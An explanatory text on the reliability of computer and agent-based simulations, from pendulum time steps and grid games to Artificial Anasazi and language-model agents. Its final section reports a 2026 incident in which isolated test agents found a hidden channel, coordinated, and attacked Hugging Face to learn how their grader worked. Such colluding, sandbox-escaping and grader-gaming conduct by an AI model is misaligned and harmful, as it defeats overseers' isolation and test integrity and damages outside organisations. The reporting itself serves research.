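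For small swings, a physicist can derive a formula for a pendulum's motion with pencil and paper. A computer can instead assume that the pendulum's acceleration stays constant for a fraction of a second, work out the new position and speed, and repeat. Both methods start from the same equation of motion, and both need a further argument that their approximations introduce little error. The computer's error is roughly proportional to the time step, so halving the step removes about half the error. If a step of 0.1 seconds puts the pendulum at 10 degrees at some later time, and a step of 0.05 seconds puts it at 9.6, that change of 0.4 degrees is about half the original error. The first answer was therefore off by about 0.8 degrees, and the true angle is near 9.2.

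Beisbart and Norton argue that using random numbers doesn't make a simulation an experiment. Nobody knows beforehand how the draws will turn out, but the draws only select which inferences the computer makes. They estimated π/4, which is 0.7854, by averaging √(1 − *x*²) over random values of *x* between 0 and 1. Two runs with 100 values gave 0.816 and 0.773, and two with 10,000 gave 0.785 and 0.787. Dice could have supplied the random values just as well, because the estimate is of the function's average, not of any property of the dice.

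Other philosophers think experiments have an advantage because they share material with their target. Francesco Guala argues that the same material causes are at work in an experiment as in its target, while a simulation corresponds to its target only in an abstract, formal way (reported in Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich 2010, *The Philosophy and Epistemology of Simulation*). Mary Morgan similarly gives simulation results less weight because the researcher manipulates mathematical objects. The traffic experiments support this view, since real drivers bring their own reaction times and habits, including any that modellers have overlooked. For example, no run of a traffic model could have revealed the students' extreme caution in the Nagoya Dome.

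Wendy Parker objects that simulation studies, like laboratory experiments, involve intervention. She and Eric Winsberg also deny that experiments are always more informative than simulations. They judge a study by whether the thing studied resembles the target in the relevant respects, and by how good our reasons are for thinking so. Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich describe a hydraulic model of San Francisco Bay that covers about 1.5 acres and uses pumps to imitate tides and rivers. It contains water, like the bay, but friction slows shallow water more than deep water, so engineers still need an argument that the small currents match the large ones. For forecasting tomorrow's weather, a good computer model is more useful than a tank of air, even though the tank contains the same material as the atmosphere.

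These positions conflict less than they seem to. Beisbart and Norton are right that a run can't contain facts about traffic that nobody put into the program. That is compatible with Parker's view, because a program built on good information can be more useful than an experiment on the wrong thing. Shared material helps mainly because it can bring in causes nobody has thought of. Someone who watches a run does discover something, but it is about what the program does.

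### Steps that nobody can follow

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls simulations *epistemically opaque* because no person can survey all the steps between the assumptions and the result. Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich mention a smallpox simulation based on Portland, Oregon. Its underlying model has about 181,000 locations and lists when each inhabitant entered and left each one they visited during the day.

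Much smaller models are opaque too. Following a board of 99 by 99 players for 217 rounds takes more than two million updates. A person checking one update every ten seconds, day and night, would need about eight months.

Beisbart and Norton point out that a person with enough patience could trace a whole simulation, and the modeller Joshua Epstein also holds that every run corresponds to a logical deduction. But a deduction that nobody has read should convince us only as far as we trust the program that produced it. According to Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich, economists largely avoid simulations because they think that understanding comes from solving a model oneself. Someone who reads only the output of a run may not notice which assumption the result depends on, because they have not worked through a derivation and seen where each assumption enters.

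### Checking the code and checking the model

Modellers distinguish *verification*, which checks that the program correctly computes what the model implies, from *validation*, which checks that the model resembles the world closely enough for the purpose at hand. For example, we could verify a new Game of Life program by running the R pentomino and seeing whether it settles at tick 1,103. The surrogate models of dengue described earlier show the difference, since they matched their simulator far better than they matched real outbreaks.

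The broader definition of computer simulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* includes choosing a model, doing the calculation, studying the output and justifying conclusions about the target. A run is only one part of this. Winsberg argues that checking whether the code solves the equations correctly is hard to separate in practice from checking whether the equations describe the target well, because modellers often adjust their equations to make them computable and then compare only the final output with data. If the output fits, the model and the code may both be right, or their errors may cancel.

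### Cooperators on a grid

A 1990s dispute about the *Prisoner's Dilemma* shows how a correct program can still mislead. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. When everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else and successful players multiply, cooperators die out.

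In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May put the players on a square grid. May, in *Necessity and Chance*, gives the rules:

- Each player either always cooperates or always defects.
- In each round, a player meets its eight neighbours and also itself. (Meeting itself makes sense if a "player" is a group that holds a territory.)
- A cooperator earns 1 from each cooperator it meets, and a defector earns *b*, which is more than 1. All other meetings pay nothing.
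- Each square then goes to the highest scorer among its owner and the eight neighbours. All squares change hands at the same moment.

When *b* is between 1.8 and 2, clusters of cooperators and defectors keep growing, colliding and breaking up. From almost any starting mixture, the share of cooperators ends up fluctuating around 31.8 per cent.

The limits of this range follow from the geometry. A cooperator surrounded by cooperators scores 9. A defector at the corner of a large square block of defectors touches five cooperators and scores 5*b*. If *b* exceeds 1.8, this is more than 9, so the block grows at its corners. A defector on a straight edge touches three cooperators and scores 3*b*, while the cooperators facing it score 6. If *b* is below 2, the block therefore shrinks along its edges.

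May also gives a rough derivation of the 31.8 per cent. A single defector in a world of cooperators grows into a pattern that is square whenever the number of rounds is a power of two. Between one square and the next, cooperators fill about 4*s*(1 − *s*)/(1 + *s*)² of the pattern, where *s* rises from 0 to 1. This expression averages 12 ln 2 − 8, or 0.318. May says that he and Nowak don't know why the number also fits random starts.

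A formula that agrees with hundreds of rounds of simulation is good verification. However, the formula and the program both assume that all squares change hands at once, so their agreement is no evidence that animals or people would behave this way.

### One player at a time

Huberman and Glance questioned that assumption in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* in 1993. They argued that natural social systems seldom have a global clock and that most people and organisms act at different times. They first repeated the original simulation, starting with one defector at the centre of a 99-by-99 board of cooperators, and got the same symmetrical pattern after 217 rounds. They then used *asynchronous* updating, in which the computer repeatedly picks one player at random and updates it while everyone else stays the same. Players changed at the same average rate as before, but within about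 a hundred generations everyone was defecting. Huberman and Glance report that this happened whenever the starting board contained at least one defector.

We can see why by following a straight edge between the two groups when *b* is 1.9.

1. Each defector on the edge scores 5.7, and the cooperators facing it score 6. Under *synchronous* updating, where all players change at once, the whole row of defectors becomes cooperators. The new edge is straight too, so the same thing happens in the next round.
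2. Under asynchronous updating, only one of these defectors switches. The defectors on either side of it now touch four cooperators instead of three, so they score 7.6.
3. The cooperators touching those two defectors score at most 7, so neither defector switches. The new cooperator is now next to players who score 7.6, and it defects again the next time the computer picks it.

Cooperators therefore no longer advance along edges, while defectors still advance at corners. The first square that defectors win beyond a corner touches at least five cooperators, so it scores at least 9.5, more than a cooperator's maximum of 9. Nowak (2006), in *Spatial Games*, gives the same explanation in general terms: chance disturbs the straight lines, and irregular boundaries favour defectors. Szabó and Tőke (1998) also note that randomness destroys the straight borders.

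Huberman and Glance considered a possible defence of the original result, that synchronous updating might stand in for delays in information. They let players act one at a time on out-of-date scores and found that longer delays led to more cooperation. But these simulations didn't reduce to the synchronous case, so anyone who thinks delays matter should include them in the model explicitly.

### What the reply established

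Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994. They scattered players irregularly, let chance affect who won a square, and replaced synchronous updating with continuous time. By May's account, cooperators and defectors could still coexist over a wide range of values of *b*. He concedes that any of these changes destroys the symmetrical patterns, and that the patterns have no direct biological significance. He also calls Huberman and Glance's position "extreme", because some biological interactions do happen in discrete rounds, such as those among insects that all breed once a year.

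Nowak's later book chapter includes a case of cooperation under asynchronous updating. When players don't meet themselves and *b* is 1.59, a three-by-three cluster of cooperators invades a world of defectors. Huberman and Glance therefore showed that the 31.8 per cent depends on synchronous updating, but not that cooperation on a grid does. Their conclusion that defection is the dominant outcome was broader than the settings they had tested could support.

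The word "persist" also needs qualification. With random updating on a finite board, only two states are permanent, all cooperators and all defectors. Nowak notes that the population must eventually reach one of them, but that this can take longer than the lifetime of the universe. No run could demonstrate such a long wait, so showing it requires an argument about the probability of extinction, like the one for infections in the SIS model.

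The order of updating matters more in some games than in others. In the Snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would rather let the other shovel, but would shovel alone rather than stay stuck. EvoLudo, a website of interactive simulations, reports that placing players on a grid reduces cooperation in this game under synchronous updating and increases it under asynchronous updating. *Evolution of Cooperation in Spatial Traveler's Dilemma Game* found very similar results under both kinds of updating in a game where two travellers claim compensation for lost luggage.

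### The Game of Life without a common clock

Conway's game also behaves differently when cells update one at a time. In a blinker, two cells are due to die and two are due to be born, and each of these four changes is equally likely to come first. If an end cell dies first, the two remaining live cells have one neighbour each and soon die too. If a birth comes first, it forms a T-shaped group of four cells, and the next change must be another birth. So half of all blinkers vanish almost immediately, and the rest turn into something else.

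The order of updating doesn't affect a square block of four live cells, because none of its cells is due to change. For the same reason, in any model of this kind, a state that is fixed under one order is fixed under every order. Whether the system reaches that state can still depend on the order, and so can anything that moves or repeats, including gliders and glider guns. In 1994 Hugues Bersini and Vincent Detours reported that asynchronous updating makes the Game of Life settle into static, maze-like patterns.

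Gliders aren't an artifact of synchronous updating, because the common clock is part of Conway's rules and the game isn't a model of anything else. Synchronous updating becomes a problem when someone treats the simulation as evidence about nature. Huberman and Glance made this complaint about computer models of evolution and the molecular origin of life.

### Checks that would have exposed the artifact

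Nowak and May had checked their result by trying different starting mixtures and board sizes, joining opposite edges of the board, and changing the number of neighbours. Coexistence survived these changes, but in all of those early runs the players updated at the same moment. Rewriting the program wouldn't have revealed the problem either, since Huberman and Glance's synchronous version reproduced the original pattern.

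A run proves what a particular program does from a particular start. To support a claim about the world, the result also has to survive changes to whatever the modeller chose for convenience and the world doesn't share. For the grid game, three checks would have been enough to raise doubts:

- **Change the order.** Update players one at a time in random order, as Huberman and Glance did.
- **Halve the time step.** This is the pendulum check. At each tick, let every player update with probability one half, and count two ticks as one round. Only about half the defectors along a straight edge would then switch at the first tick, so the edge would immediately become ragged.
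- **Remove other conveniences.** If players don't meet themselves, Nowak's calculations put the range in which both kinds of cluster keep growing at 1.6 to 1.67 instead of 1.8 to 2, which is only a third as wide.

The textbook chapter *Part III. Spatial interactions on a grid* builds two of these checks into its program. It starts from the 31.8 per cent result with *b* at 1.85 and lets readers turn off self-play and synchronous updating. Under Nowak's thresholds, only clusters of defectors can keep growing at that value once self-play is off. Simulations with language-model agents need similar checks, such as changing the wording of prompts and the order of turns.

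Halving the time step is also informative for the routing game, where the overreacting drivers all adjusted their choice of road every day. With two identical roads and *a* = 10, a small imbalance in traffic grows by half each day and switches from one road to the other. If a random half of the drivers adjusted each day, the imbalance would shrink to a quarter of its size daily, and traffic would settle at an even split. Real commuters do travel on a shared daily schedule, but they don't all reconsider their route every morning. A forecaster would have to find out how many do before using the model to predict real congestion.

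## Growing a pattern as explanation, and agents whose rules are opaque

Changing the update order or halving the time step can show that a simulated pattern doesn't depend on choices the programmer made for convenience. But a pattern can pass these checks and still arise in the world for a different reason than in the program. In *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*, Epstein (1999) summed up his strong position on what simulations contribute to explanation in a motto: "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence."

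To grow a pattern, a modeller runs an agent-based model with simple local rules and sees whether the pattern appears. If it does, the rules have *generative sufficiency*, meaning they are demonstrably enough to produce it.

Epstein applies the motto only to questions about how large-scale patterns form. He considers growing a pattern necessary for explaining it, but not sufficient. For example, a short mathematical procedure draws a convincing fern by plotting the tip first, then a few outer branches, then a piece of root, then more of the tip. No fern grows like that, so the procedure doesn't explain ferns. Several sets of rules may also grow the same pattern equally well. Epstein calls each set a candidate explanation, and says researchers then have to test the rules themselves, perhaps in a psychology laboratory.

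### Why an equilibrium isn't enough

Economists often explain a pattern by proving that it is a Nash equilibrium, in which no one gains by changing only their own strategy. Epstein replies that such a proof may explain why the pattern persists, but not how people reached it. Some proofs establish that an equilibrium exists by assuming there is none and deriving a contradiction, which doesn't show how people could reach one.

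A model may also take far too long to reach the pattern. Epstein (2005), in *Remarks on the Foundations of Agent-Based Generative Social Science*, cites a model of economic classes in which the time to reach equilibrium grows exponentially with both the number of agents and their memory length. With more than 100 agents and a memory length above 10, that time is astronomical.

People may not even move towards the equilibrium. *Inverse Generative Social Science* (Epstein, 2023) recounts an early experiment at the RAND Corporation in which two researchers, one of them the head of RAND's mathematics department, played the Prisoner's Dilemma 100 times in a row. Both knew when the game would end. Defecting is best in the last round because the other player can't retaliate later, so it is also best in the round before, and so on back to the start. Yet one player cooperated in 68 per cent of the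 rounds and the other in 78 per cent.

This is a good objection to treating an equilibrium as a full explanation. It matters less for the price-of-anarchy bounds, many of which also hold for learners whose play never converges.

### Every run is a deduction

Some social scientists object that simulations only display results, without deducing them as mathematicians do. Epstein answers that every run is a deduction. The agents' starting states act as axioms, each rule has the form "if *x*, then *y*", and the computer applies the rules one step at a time until it reaches the final state.

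Models that involve chance are no exception, because computers normally produce "random" numbers by a fixed procedure. A simple procedure multiplies the last number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16. Starting from 7, it always gives 6, 1, 8, 11 and so on. Anyone who saves the starting number can repeat the run exactly.

When we run a model, we usually deduce a more detailed outcome than the pattern we want to explain. Suppose three people hold 3, 2 and 1 units of wealth, and we want to explain this inequality regardless of who holds which amount. The amounts can be assigned to the people in six ways, and a model succeeds if it produces any of them.

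Epstein treats a model run like a proof, but a proof explains a result only if its premises are credible. He accepts this when he writes that we explain a regularity by deducing it "from premises we accept". For an agent-based model, those premises include the agents' rules.

### Artificial Anasazi

The Artificial Anasazi project tried to grow the real history of Long House Valley in north-eastern Arizona. The Kayenta Anasazi, ancestors of the modern Pueblo peoples, farmed maize there until about 1300 and then left. Archaeologists have long wondered whether a worsening environment was enough to drive them out.

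Axtell, Epstein and colleagues, in *Population growth and collapse in a multiagent model of the Kayenta Anasazi*, describe the data. Tree rings, pollen and sediments allowed researchers to estimate how much maize each hectare could have produced in each year. Surveys of ruins gave the number of households and where they lived. The simulation starts in the year 800, and its agents are households of five people with these rules:

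- A household eats 800 kilograms of maize a year and can store up to two years' supply.
- Each April it adds its stored maize to the harvest it expects, which it estimates from last year's. If the total won't last the year, it looks for a new farm.
- It takes the nearest free plot that it expects to feed all five people. If there is none, it leaves the valley.
- It lives within a kilometre of the farm if possible, preferably on less productive land and close to water.
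- When a daughter grows up, she starts a new household.

An earlier version of the model produced far too many people. Changing the households' characteristics to correct this made the population collapse too soon. Axtell and colleagues therefore let households differ in when they died, when they stopped having children and how readily they split. They also let the average harvest and its variability change. This gave them eight adjustable parameters, and they searched for the values that best matched the historical number of households. The best fit had an average harvest about 60 per cent of the original figure, with four times the variability.

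The best run followed the historical population closely, although it was too low for the first 200 years and too high at the peak just after 1100. Because Axtell and colleagues chose the parameters to match this record, the close fit is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be. The simulated settlements also clustered along the borders between types of land and moved north over the centuries, as the real ones did. This match is better evidence because the parameter search used only the total population.

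The model failed to reproduce the final abandonment. The real valley was empty after 1300, but in the simulation a smaller population remained, mostly in the north. Axtell and colleagues infer that some people could have stayed but left with the rest for social reasons. They also suggest that disease may have killed many people, or that too few remained to keep their institutions going. This inference depends on the rest of the model being right. If the fitted harvests are slightly too high for the last decades, the simulated survivors may be an error, and the environment alone could have emptied the valley.

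### How much the households add

Janssen (2009), in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, rebuilt the model and asked how much of the fit came from the households' behaviour. He compared it with a model that has no household behaviour and sets the population equal to the valley's *carrying capacity*, the number of households the land could feed. He concluded that the fit depends on two parameters that adjust this capacity, and that the households' behaviour improves the fit only modestly.

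We can see why from the harvest formula and the settings Janssen lists. A plot's expected harvest is the standard yield for its land type and that year's weather, multiplied by the plot's soil quality and an overall adjustment. Capacity is the number of plots that can feed one household. In the northern and middle parts of the valley, the standard yield in an average year is 821 kilograms per hectare. Suppose soil quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 1. With the original settings, an adjustment of 1 and a standard deviation in soil quality of 0.1, about 60 per cent of hectares produce the 800 kilograms a household needs. With Janssen's fitted values, 0.56 and 0.4, only about 3 per cent do.

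Under the fitted values, capacity also depends heavily on the weather:

| Weather | Standard yield (kg per hectare) | Hectares that can feed a household |
|---|---|---|
| Severe drought | 617 | 0.05% |
| Average | 821 | 3% |
| Very wet | 1,153 | 27% |

These percentages leave out random variation within a year, and stored maize reduces the effect of a single drought. But they show how climate records alone can produce a population curve with large rises and falls, almost regardless of how a household chooses its next farm.

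When Janssen fitted the carrying-capacity model by itself, he got nearly the same two values, an adjustment of 0.54 or 0.56 (depending on how he measured the error) and a standard deviation of 0.4. For the total population, then, Artificial Anasazi mostly supports the claim that food supply limited the number of households. Most of this finding about the valley doesn't need agents. The agents matter more for where people lived, since carrying capacity alone doesn't determine which suitable plots they would choose.

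Janssen also found that the code advances one year at a time, although the published description implies monthly steps, and he followed the code. He could detect this mismatch only because the rules were written down.

### Possible explanations

In *The Explanatory Potential of Artificial Societies*, Grüne-Yanoff argues that Artificial Anasazi doesn't give a causal explanation of the valley's history. He contrasts it with a simulated car crash, which can explain why a particular part of the windscreen broke because it uses well-confirmed laws of mechanics and measured properties of the car. We have no comparable evidence for the households' rules, because nobody can observe the Anasazi or experiment on them. The modellers relied on studies of later farming peoples, but small farming societies differ widely in how much their members help one another and share.

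Experiments on living people would raise another problem. The simulated households follow the same rules while they settle an empty valley, crowd onto poor land, endure a slow decline and finally face a collapse. Experimenters would have to check that people behave the same way in all these conditions. If they did, Grüne-Yanoff argues, we would already have learned everything interesting from the experiments and the simulation would be unnecessary. That conclusion goes too far, because experiments on individual decisions wouldn't show how hundreds of households affect one another over five centuries.

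Grüne-Yanoff thinks that even a *possible* causal explanation from the model is worth little when there are thousands of possibilities. A list of suspects brings a detective close to solving a case if it has three names on it, but doesn't help her if it includes everyone in the city.

He allows that such simulations can offer a possible *functional* explanation, which breaks a system's ability into simpler abilities of its parts without identifying what produces those. He illustrates this with an early climate model that became unstable after about four simulated weeks. The modellers stabilised it by assuming that air never loses kinetic energy to friction, which they knew was false. Their success showed that the model needed some stabilising mechanism, but not what stabilises the real atmosphere. Similarly, a simulated population disperses in a drought because its households can move and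 look for better land.

By this standard, Artificial Anasazi doesn't provide even a possible functional explanation, because it doesn't reproduce the abandonment. Modellers could easily add a rule that each departing household takes many others with it. Grüne-Yanoff thinks this would explain little, because the rule too closely resembles the mass departure it is supposed to explain.

His standard for a causal explanation is demanding. A full causal history of the valley requires the right household rules, but a partial causal claim, such as "poor harvests reduced the population", does not. The evidence for that claim comes from tree rings and ruins as well as from the simulation. Janssen's result strengthens the claim by showing that it hardly depends on the rules that nobody can check.

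### Explaining with laws

Another objection to Epstein's motto is that a law can explain a pattern without anyone growing it. In the story of the leaning tower of Pisa, Galileo drops a heavy object and a light one, and they land at the same time. Epstein himself says that we explain this by deducing from Newton's laws that acceleration doesn't depend on mass. But he can reply that two falling objects aren't a collective pattern, so the motto doesn't apply to them.

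Phantom traffic jams are a harder case, because they clearly are collective patterns. The condition *V*′(*h*) > *a*/2 explains why evenly spaced traffic breaks down, and physicists derived it without simulating any cars. Epstein could answer that the derivation starts from a rule for individual drivers and follows a disturbance as it grows, so it does show how a jam begins. This seems right, but it weakens the motto, which would then require an account of how individuals produce the pattern, with simulation as only one way of finding it.

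The 2023 essay is stricter about equations for whole populations. Epstein grants that an epidemic equation may produce the same curve of cases as an agent-based model, but says it doesn't show how interacting people generate that curve. This is too strong for the SIS equation, which we derived from individuals' rates of contact and recovery. His argument about policy is better. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials could use equations to estimate what share of people needed a vaccine, but not to work out how to persuade frightened or misinformed people to accept one. That requires a model of how people decide.

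### Searching for rules by computer

Epstein's essay also responds to the worry that a pattern may have too many possible explanations. In *inverse generative social science*, researchers start from the pattern and let a computer search for rules that produce it. They supply only the ingredients of possible rules and the ways to combine them. The search keeps the rules whose results come closest to the pattern, mixes and mutates them, and repeats. Epstein calls finding many rules that work "an embarrassment of riches, not an embarrassment", and compares them with the several models that hurricane forecasters use to draw a range of possible paths.

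Gunaratne and Garibay (2020), in *Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors behind the socio-agricultural behavior*, applied this method to Artificial Anasazi. They replaced the rule that a household takes the nearest free plot with combinations of nine factors, such as soil quality, last year's yield and the number of neighbours. They ran 20 searches, each with 50 candidate rules over 100 generations. In 15 of them, the best rule had an error below 733.6, the lowest published error for the nearest-plot rule. The table lists some of the best rules.

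| Rule for choosing a new farm | Lowest error in each search that found it |
|---|---|
| Move to a different zone of the valley | 715, 724, 730, 753 |
| Choose the best soil | 706, 729 |
| Choose the highest yield last year | 714 |
| Combine soil, a new zone and neighbours | 701 |
| Combine six factors | 687 |

The zone rule alone ranges over 38 points, because chance and small changes in the other parameters affect each run. All 20 winners together range over only 68 points, so a difference of ten or twenty points between two rules in the table is very weak evidence of which one the households followed.

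The search did produce evidence against the original nearest-plot rule. Gunaratne and Garibay ran that rule and three of the new ones 100 times each, and the three new rules, which all favoured good soil, had significantly lower errors. They conclude that households probably looked for better land and for company, which agrees with other archaeological evidence. However, the paper is inconsistent about distance. Nearer plots get a higher score in the methods section, but the discussion interprets a high score as a preference for plots farther away.

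This result partly supports both sides. As Grüne-Yanoff feared, a search can find many rules that match the same history about equally well. But it can also eliminate some, and Epstein never claimed that fit alone should decide between the rest. For forecasting, it matters whether the remaining rules give the same predictions under new conditions. Suppose a new plot of poor land had opened next to a village. Households that wanted the nearest plot would have taken it, while those that wanted the best soil would have ignored it, even if both rules had produced the same population curve in the past. A forecaster should run all the remaining rules and report where their predictions differ.

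### When a language model replaces the rule

Some researchers now have a large language model make the agents' decisions. The program gives the model a description of a person, called a *persona*, along with the person's situation, and asks what the person does. The researchers don't have to write a rule for how a household chooses a farm, which was the most doubtful part of Artificial Anasazi.

Such a run is still a deduction in Epstein's sense, as long as the computation is repeatable. But its premises include billions of numerical weights that nobody can read as claims about people. If explaining means deducing from premises we accept, this is a serious problem, because we can't accept or reject a premise that nobody can state. Someone like Janssen also couldn't find an error in the agents' decision rule by comparing it with its published description.

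A defender can fairly reply that nobody can write down the rules in a real person's head either. Psychologists learn about people by observing what they do in different situations, and researchers can study a language model in the same way. Suppose they observe that simulated villagers stop helping those who never help others, and that cooperation in the village then survives. A possible functional explanation is that the villagers' ability to punish freeloaders sustains cooperation. The researchers still wouldn't know why the simulated villagers punish anyone, or whether real villagers do so for the same reasons.

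A second problem is that the language model's training data may include the result. Published studies describe how people play the Prisoner's Dilemma and how neighbourhoods become segregated. A model trained on these studies might recognise the situation and reproduce the known outcome. The researchers would then have built the pattern into the simulation without noticing. Researchers also used the historical record to set eight parameters in Artificial Anasazi, but anyone can list those parameters and see what they do. With a language model, researchers need indirect tests, such as disguising a famous game or asking about results that were unpublished when the model was trained.

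The way a prompt is written can also change what the agents do. In May 2026, Ye and colleagues reported that reformatting a persona moved the rate of cooperation by 76 percentage points in one language model and by 1 point in another. A shift of 76 points means that the first model's rate was at most 24 per cent under one layout and at least 76 per cent under another. A researcher using that model could grow a mostly cooperative or a mostly uncooperative population by choosing a layout. The layout has in effect become one of the agents' rules, though it corresponds to nothing in the people they represent. The second model's agents were much less sensitive to layout, but they could still misrepresent people in the same way under every layout.

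### Comparing simulated people with real ones

If nobody can inspect the agents' rule, the case for a simulation has to rest on validation against what people do. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed simulations with language-model agents and found that validation was generally poor. Many studies only judged subjectively whether the agents' behaviour was believable. This test is especially weak for language models because they are trained to produce text that resembles what people write. Larooij and Törnberg expect language models to make the old problems of agent-based modelling worse, partly because the models' opacity makes it harder to separate causes.

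The defenders' best evidence comes from studies that predict what particular people or samples will do. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then had a language model use each transcript to answer questions as that person. On a standard social survey, these agents matched people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. That is impressive because people's inconsistency limits how well anyone could predict them.

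In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and of 0.90 in the experiments whose results were unpublished and so couldn't have been in the training text. The model's success therefore can't be due entirely to recalling published results. But a high correlation doesn't show that the predicted effects were the right size, since doubling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged.

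These studies support using language models to predict survey answers or to decide which experiments are worth running on people. In that role, language models resemble the surrogate models described earlier, which can be useful without explaining anything. The evidence is much weaker for collective outcomes, because the people in these surveys didn't react to one another. In Granovetter's crowd of 100, a simulation could get 99 people exactly right and still predict a riot of one person instead of 100. Simulated people who all rely on one language model may also share its mistakes.

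A more convincing test would compare whole simulated groups with real ones. It would word the same personas in several ways and use outcomes that the language model can't have read about. Validation is simpler when the population being studied is made up of language-model agents, because the model is then part of the system and not a stand-in for people.

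## Forecasting harm in large populations of AI agents

To forecast what 10,000 language-model agents will do, a company that plans to deploy them can first run 100 and watch. Nobody can read the rule that these agents follow, but the deployed agents will follow the same rule as the 100 in the trial.

The deployed population will be larger than the tested one, may have tools that were not in the test, and may meet agents built by other companies. The company will also replace the model from time to time. Experiments on whole populations give some idea of how much these differences matter.

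### Agreeing on a letter

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a game. At each step, the program picked two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five games but didn't mention that the agent belonged to a population. The researchers tested four models separately: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama.

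Every population came to use a single letter. With three of the four models, this happened by the 15th round, and groups of 200 agents took about as many rounds as groups of 24.

An older and much simpler model, the *naming game*, predicted that the agents would agree on a letter and roughly how quickly, but not which letter they would choose. Its agents also remember past plays and use them to guess what the next partner will say. But the model treats all letters alike, so it predicts that each is equally likely to win. In the experiments, some letters won much more often than others, and the favourites differed between language models.

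### A bias that first choices don't reveal

When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, individual agents overwhelmingly picked A, and so did populations. Individual preferences could explain the populations' choice, so Ashery and colleagues looked for two letters that agents had no preference between and found Q and M. In thousands of trials, agents with empty memories chose each about half the time, whichever model they used. Yet populations settled on one of the two letters more often than the other.

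The researchers traced the bias in Llama 3.1 to an agent's third game. In its first game, an agent chose M 50.8 per cent of the time. In its second, it nearly always kept a letter that had matched and dropped one that hadn't, which still favoured neither letter. By the third game, some agents had tried both letters and failed to match each time. Those that had tried M first returned to it 85 per cent of the time, while those that had tried Q first returned to it only 45 per cent of the time.

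The chance of choosing M in the third game, averaged over the eight most common memories, was 56.3 per cent. Agents that had failed twice accounted for nearly four-fifths of the excess over 50 per cent. From then on, agents encountered M more often in successful games, which made them choose it even more often.

Single-agent tests can reveal a collective bias if they cover the situations that the group will create. Ashery and colleagues found the 56.3 per cent figure by querying one agent at a time with different memories. Their conclusion that one can't easily deduce the collective bias from isolated agents is true of the usual test, which questions an agent once with an empty memory.

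With two letters and five remembered games, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories. Researchers could measure its response to each one and use the results as a surrogate for the language model. With ten letters, there are ten billion possible memories of five games. An agent that remembers documents and conversations has far more possible memories, so nobody can test them all.

Similarly, in the simulated fishery described earlier, the effect of retraining one agent on a text poorly predicted the effect of retraining all five.

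### How many agents it takes to change a convention

Ashery and colleagues then started populations in full agreement on one letter and added *committed* agents that always played the other. The share of committed agents needed to convert everyone is between 10 and 40 per cent in theoretical models, and an experiment with people supported a figure of 25 per cent. For the language models, the share ranged from 2 per cent for Llama 3, which is one agent in a population of 48, to 67 per cent for Llama 2. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned their weaker letter without any committed agents.

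Part of this range may come from the set-up, because the Llama 3 populations were twice as large as the others and had shorter memories. All four models are also old by now, and choosing letters is very different from real work. Still, anyone who had measured the threshold in one version of Llama would have had to measure it again after an update. They would also have had to do so after changing the prompt. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that the change of layout they tested had a huge effect on one model and almost none on another.

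### Why copies don't average out

Copies of one model may share mistakes, like the individuals exposed to shared shocks in the section on mean-field equations. To see how much this matters, suppose that each of *N* agents produces a result with variance σ², and that every pair of results has correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains *N* terms of σ² and *N*(*N* − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average:

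σ²[(1 − ρ)/*N* + ρ]

The first term shrinks as the population grows, but the second doesn't. The table gives the standard deviation of the average.

| Correlation ρ | 100 agents | 10,000 agents | Independent agents with the same spread as the 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10σ | 0.01σ | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.14σ | 0.10σ | 99 |
| 0.1 | 0.33σ | 0.32σ | 10 |

For example, suppose that each of 10,000 agents has a 1 per cent chance of making a harmful mistake on any given day. If their mistakes are independent, they make about 100 a day, and usually between 80 and 120. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.1, the average can still be 100, but the agents might make about 68 mistakes on 99 days out of 100 and about 3,230 on the remaining day, when something misleads nearly a third of them at once.

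A 50-day trial would miss the bad day 60 per cent of the time, and the agents would then look safer than they are. Running more copies wouldn't help, because they would all face the same 50 days. The company would do better to test fewer copies on a wider range of inputs.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests on tens of thousands of agents. Each had its own task, and OpenAI had tried to isolate them from one another and from the internet. The evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages. In under a week they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models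 and datasets. About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of one internal research model.

Impossible tasks seem to have been the main trigger. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

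The agents soon found a shortcut to the answers. But they had read the published paper about the test, and they assumed in their written reasoning that an automated grader would reject answers obtained that way. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) points out that the attack could not have improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how agents got their answers. Hundreds of agents shared this mistaken assumption, and adding more copies did not correct it.

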